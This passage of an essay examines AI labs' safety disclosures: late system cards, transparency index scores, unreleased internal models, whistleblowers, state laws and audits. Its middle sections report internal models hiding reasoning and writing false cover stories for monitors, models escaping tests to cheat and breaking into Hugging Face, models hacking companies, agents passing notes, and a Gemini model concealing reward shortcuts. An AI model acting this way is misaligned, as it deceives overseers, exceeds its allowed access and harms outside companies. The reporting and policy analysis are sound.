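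That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They also complained that the first card gave no real detail about outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had taken part. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

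That settled the question about testing, five months after the launch. The rest of the dispute was mainly about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview and had said a fuller report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted "deployment" to mean the day the public can first use a model. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. Google did eventually publish a longer report, so commercial secrecy probably wasn't the main reason for the delay, and haste is a more likely one.

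Other companies had similar lapses that year. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks after launching it. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model". Safety researchers criticised Meta's card for Llama 4 as too brief. A company could break a voluntary promise in 2025 and suffer little more than bad publicity, though these lapses are not evidence that the models were dangerous.

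### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and scores 13 companies on 100 pieces of information about each one's flagship model. Of these, 34 concern data, chips and other inputs, 30 concern the model and its risks, and 36 concern how people use it. Two members of the team scored every item separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their scores, and these challenges raised scores by almost ten points on average.

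The table gives each company's total, and the share of available points it earned on four topics.

| Company | Total out of 100 | Compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model | Monitoring after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 22% | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% | 43% |
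| Amazon | 39 | 11% | 40% | 60% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 44% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 43% |
| xAI | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of that fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition introduced 55 new items, kept only nine unchanged and made several others stricter. It also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, which all scored below average. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 on the harder 2025 index.

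Some companies' scores fell too far to explain this way. Stanford HAI reported that Meta's dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The share of companies that agreed to report on themselves also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

In practice, labs decide separately how open to be about their methods and about risk, which the scores by topic show more clearly than the totals. OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for disclosures about compute, but most of the points for risks and safeguards. DeepSeek disclosed a fair amount about its chips but little about risk, and earned no points for monitoring.

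A point on the index means that a company disclosed something, not that the disclosure was accurate or complete. Only IBM published its risk tests in a form that outsiders could rerun. Its score of 95 is weak evidence of what a frontier lab could achieve, because IBM sells small models to businesses, which may demand such assurances before they buy.

Training compute is a borderline case for disclosure. Publishing it helps outsiders follow how fast the technology is moving, but also lets competitors see the scale of a lab's effort, though not its method. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (2026), the data researcher Hannah Ritchie argued that labs could publish the compute used to train each model almost immediately. She quoted Sam Altman's wish to be "extremely transparent" and Dario Amodei's statement that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

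A more serious gap is that the index scores each company on a model it has already released, so a company loses no points for saying nothing about a stronger model that only its staff can use.

### Models that only the lab uses

Labs publish system cards when they release a model, so a model used only inside the lab may go without one for months or never get one. This matters more as unreleased models get further ahead of public ones. At the pace METR measured, a model kept internal for four months can handle tasks about twice as long as the best model the public can test. The lab's staff may also be using it to build the next model.

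On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an account of internal debates at the two companies based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had become difficult or impossible to contain in tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for the people monitoring it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

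An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

Because Mills's sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results, outsiders can't tell how common these doubts are. But neither respondent whose reply Axios printed denied them, and Anthropic accepted that internal models carry risks. One proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also remove the usual occasion for publishing a system card, even though the public has most reason to want one for the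 strongest models.

The summer's escapes from test environments had already shown that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, Fortune, 2026) describes how OpenAI models left a test environment to cheat on an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards for the test, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the models' actions. Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions. In September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

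Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, discussed these incidents at a briefing in Washington on 29 September, which Fortune reported on 2 October. Chan said models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and often run without safeguards. Labs' published evaluations may therefore not represent the conditions in which staff use a model. Chan thought missing safeguards might have contributed to some of the incidents, but did not name one.

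Testers can have a good reason to turn safeguards off, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests would hide the worst a model could do. But the test environment then has to be secure, and in these cases it wasn't. Chan's point about published evaluations is harder to answer. Testing the public version with its filters on reveals little about the risks of a version that staff run without them.

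Hugging Face disclosed in July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, so the public would have heard of the incident even if OpenAI had said nothing. But an escape that damages only a lab's own systems has no outside victim to report it. OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before the attack. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", so even a lab may be unsure what happened.

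### What staff may say

When an incident has no outside victim, employees may be the only people who can tell outsiders about it. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and OpenAI released former employees from the promise. OpenAI's ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered trade secrets, so the exit agreements protected its reputation rather than its methods.

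The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to apply such agreements to concerns about risk, and to let staff raise those concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. The signers accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, so their requests separated methods from risks in much the same way as the Seoul pledge had a few weeks earlier.

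Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit over safety and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, Digital Market Reports wrote.

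Robinson's departure is more directly relevant to disclosure than the earlier ones over OpenAI's research direction, because outsiders depend on the reports that Robinson's team wrote. But readers can't tell from a claim that the culture is broken whether those reports left anything out. Someone who resigns publicly loses a job and usually still can't describe confidential test results, so outsiders learn very little. Both people could criticise their employers openly, which suggests that staff have more freedom than people leaving OpenAI had before May 2024. Even so, the people who spoke to Axios in November did so anonymously.

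### Findings that labs publish against themselves

Labs sometimes publish findings that embarrass them. On 13 October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google described a mistake in a training run. It had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then discussed shortcuts openly 61% less often, but it still took them, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

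Nobody outside Google would have known about this mistake if the company had kept quiet. The account helps competitors, because any of them could make the same error and take the cleaner reasoning as a sign that their model had improved. The account may also help explain the hidden reasoning that Mills's sources described, though they did not say what caused it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also admitted that they had been running models without normal safeguards when the break-ins happened. That took some candour, but both companies had outside victims and would have found it hard to stay silent. Google's account is better evidence of openness because Google faced no such pressure.

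A lab that reports some of its failures still chooses which ones. In 2025, the same company reportedly blocked research showing that Gemini was less safe than its rivals. An auditor could help outsiders better judge the published failures by comparing them with a lab's full internal record of incidents and reporting how many the lab had left out, without describing its methods.

### What labs must now disclose

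State laws have begun to replace voluntary promises. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its most extensive duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident.

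| Measure | What the company must provide | Who receives it | From | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The public | January 2026 | The framework must cover them; the reports come only at release |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; serious incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services, with legal protection from public-records requests | January 2026 | Yes |
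| New York, RAISE Act | A framework and reports like California's | The public | January 2027 | As in California |
| New York, RAISE Act | Assessments of risk from internal use; serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, also exempt from public-records requests | January 2027 | Yes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Access for a yearly independent audit | The auditor | 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit |
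| White House Accord (voluntary) | A plan for safety controls; access for an outside auditor | The auditor and a committee of the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Depends on the scope of the audit |

The state laws in California and New York separate methods from risks more carefully than the labs' own promises did. In California, a company's framework must explain how it protects the weights of unreleased models and governs its own use of those models, according to Latham & Watkins. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. The public can't read these summaries, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that companies may also cut trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Regulators should therefore learn much more than the public, which will have to trust that someone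 in the state government can understand the information.

New York will give the public a little more information. From 2028 its new office must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Incident reports must also record whether the incident involved the lab's own use of a model, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. If the office publishes that breakdown, outsiders will get their first rough count of accidents with unreleased models.

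SB 53 defines a serious incident narrowly, however. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during an evaluation, so it is not obvious that OpenAI had to report it.

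The revenue threshold also means that the laws require the least from the research-first labs that the public already knows least about. While it has no revenue, Safe Superintelligence doesn't have to publish a framework or send California summaries about its internal models, however strong they become. A developer below the threshold that has trained a large enough model must still report serious incidents, and must publish some information when it releases the model, but Safe Superintelligence may not release one for years.

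California also protects whistleblowers who work on serious risks at the labs. Labs may not punish them for reporting a grave danger to the authorities or to a manager with the power to deal with it. The protection doesn't cover people who speak to journalists, as Mills's sources did. New York's law doesn't protect whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

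### Auditors

Auditors could check labs' claims about themselves without making the labs' methods public. The Illinois law that the governor signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual audits, as Morrison Foerster explained that month. It takes effect at the start of 2027. If auditors check a safety framework like California's, they will have to look at internal use too.

The White House Accord could bring in auditors sooner. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In December the companies agreed that, by the end of the month, each would form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January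 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it had examined a model. Each company will also hire its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance services and would benefit from strict rules about who may do this work, but financial auditors have also long had a reason to please the companies that hire them. The White House is considering whether to make the agreement binding, according to Open Magazine's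 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### The government's undisclosed tests

The US government also tests frontier models under a voluntary framework that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Companies can give officials access to a model up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions "to promote accountability and public trust".

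The public can't see how this system works. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The government has shown that it can keep a model off the market. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a licensing system in practice, although the order itself says it creates no licensing requirement.

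Officials have good reason to hide some details. If they published their tests of hacking ability, developers could train models to pass them, and the questions might help attackers. But officials could say which kinds of danger they test for, which models they have examined and how often they have asked a company to delay or limit a release. This would show the public whether the tests ever change what a company does, without revealing anyone's methods to the labs' competitors.
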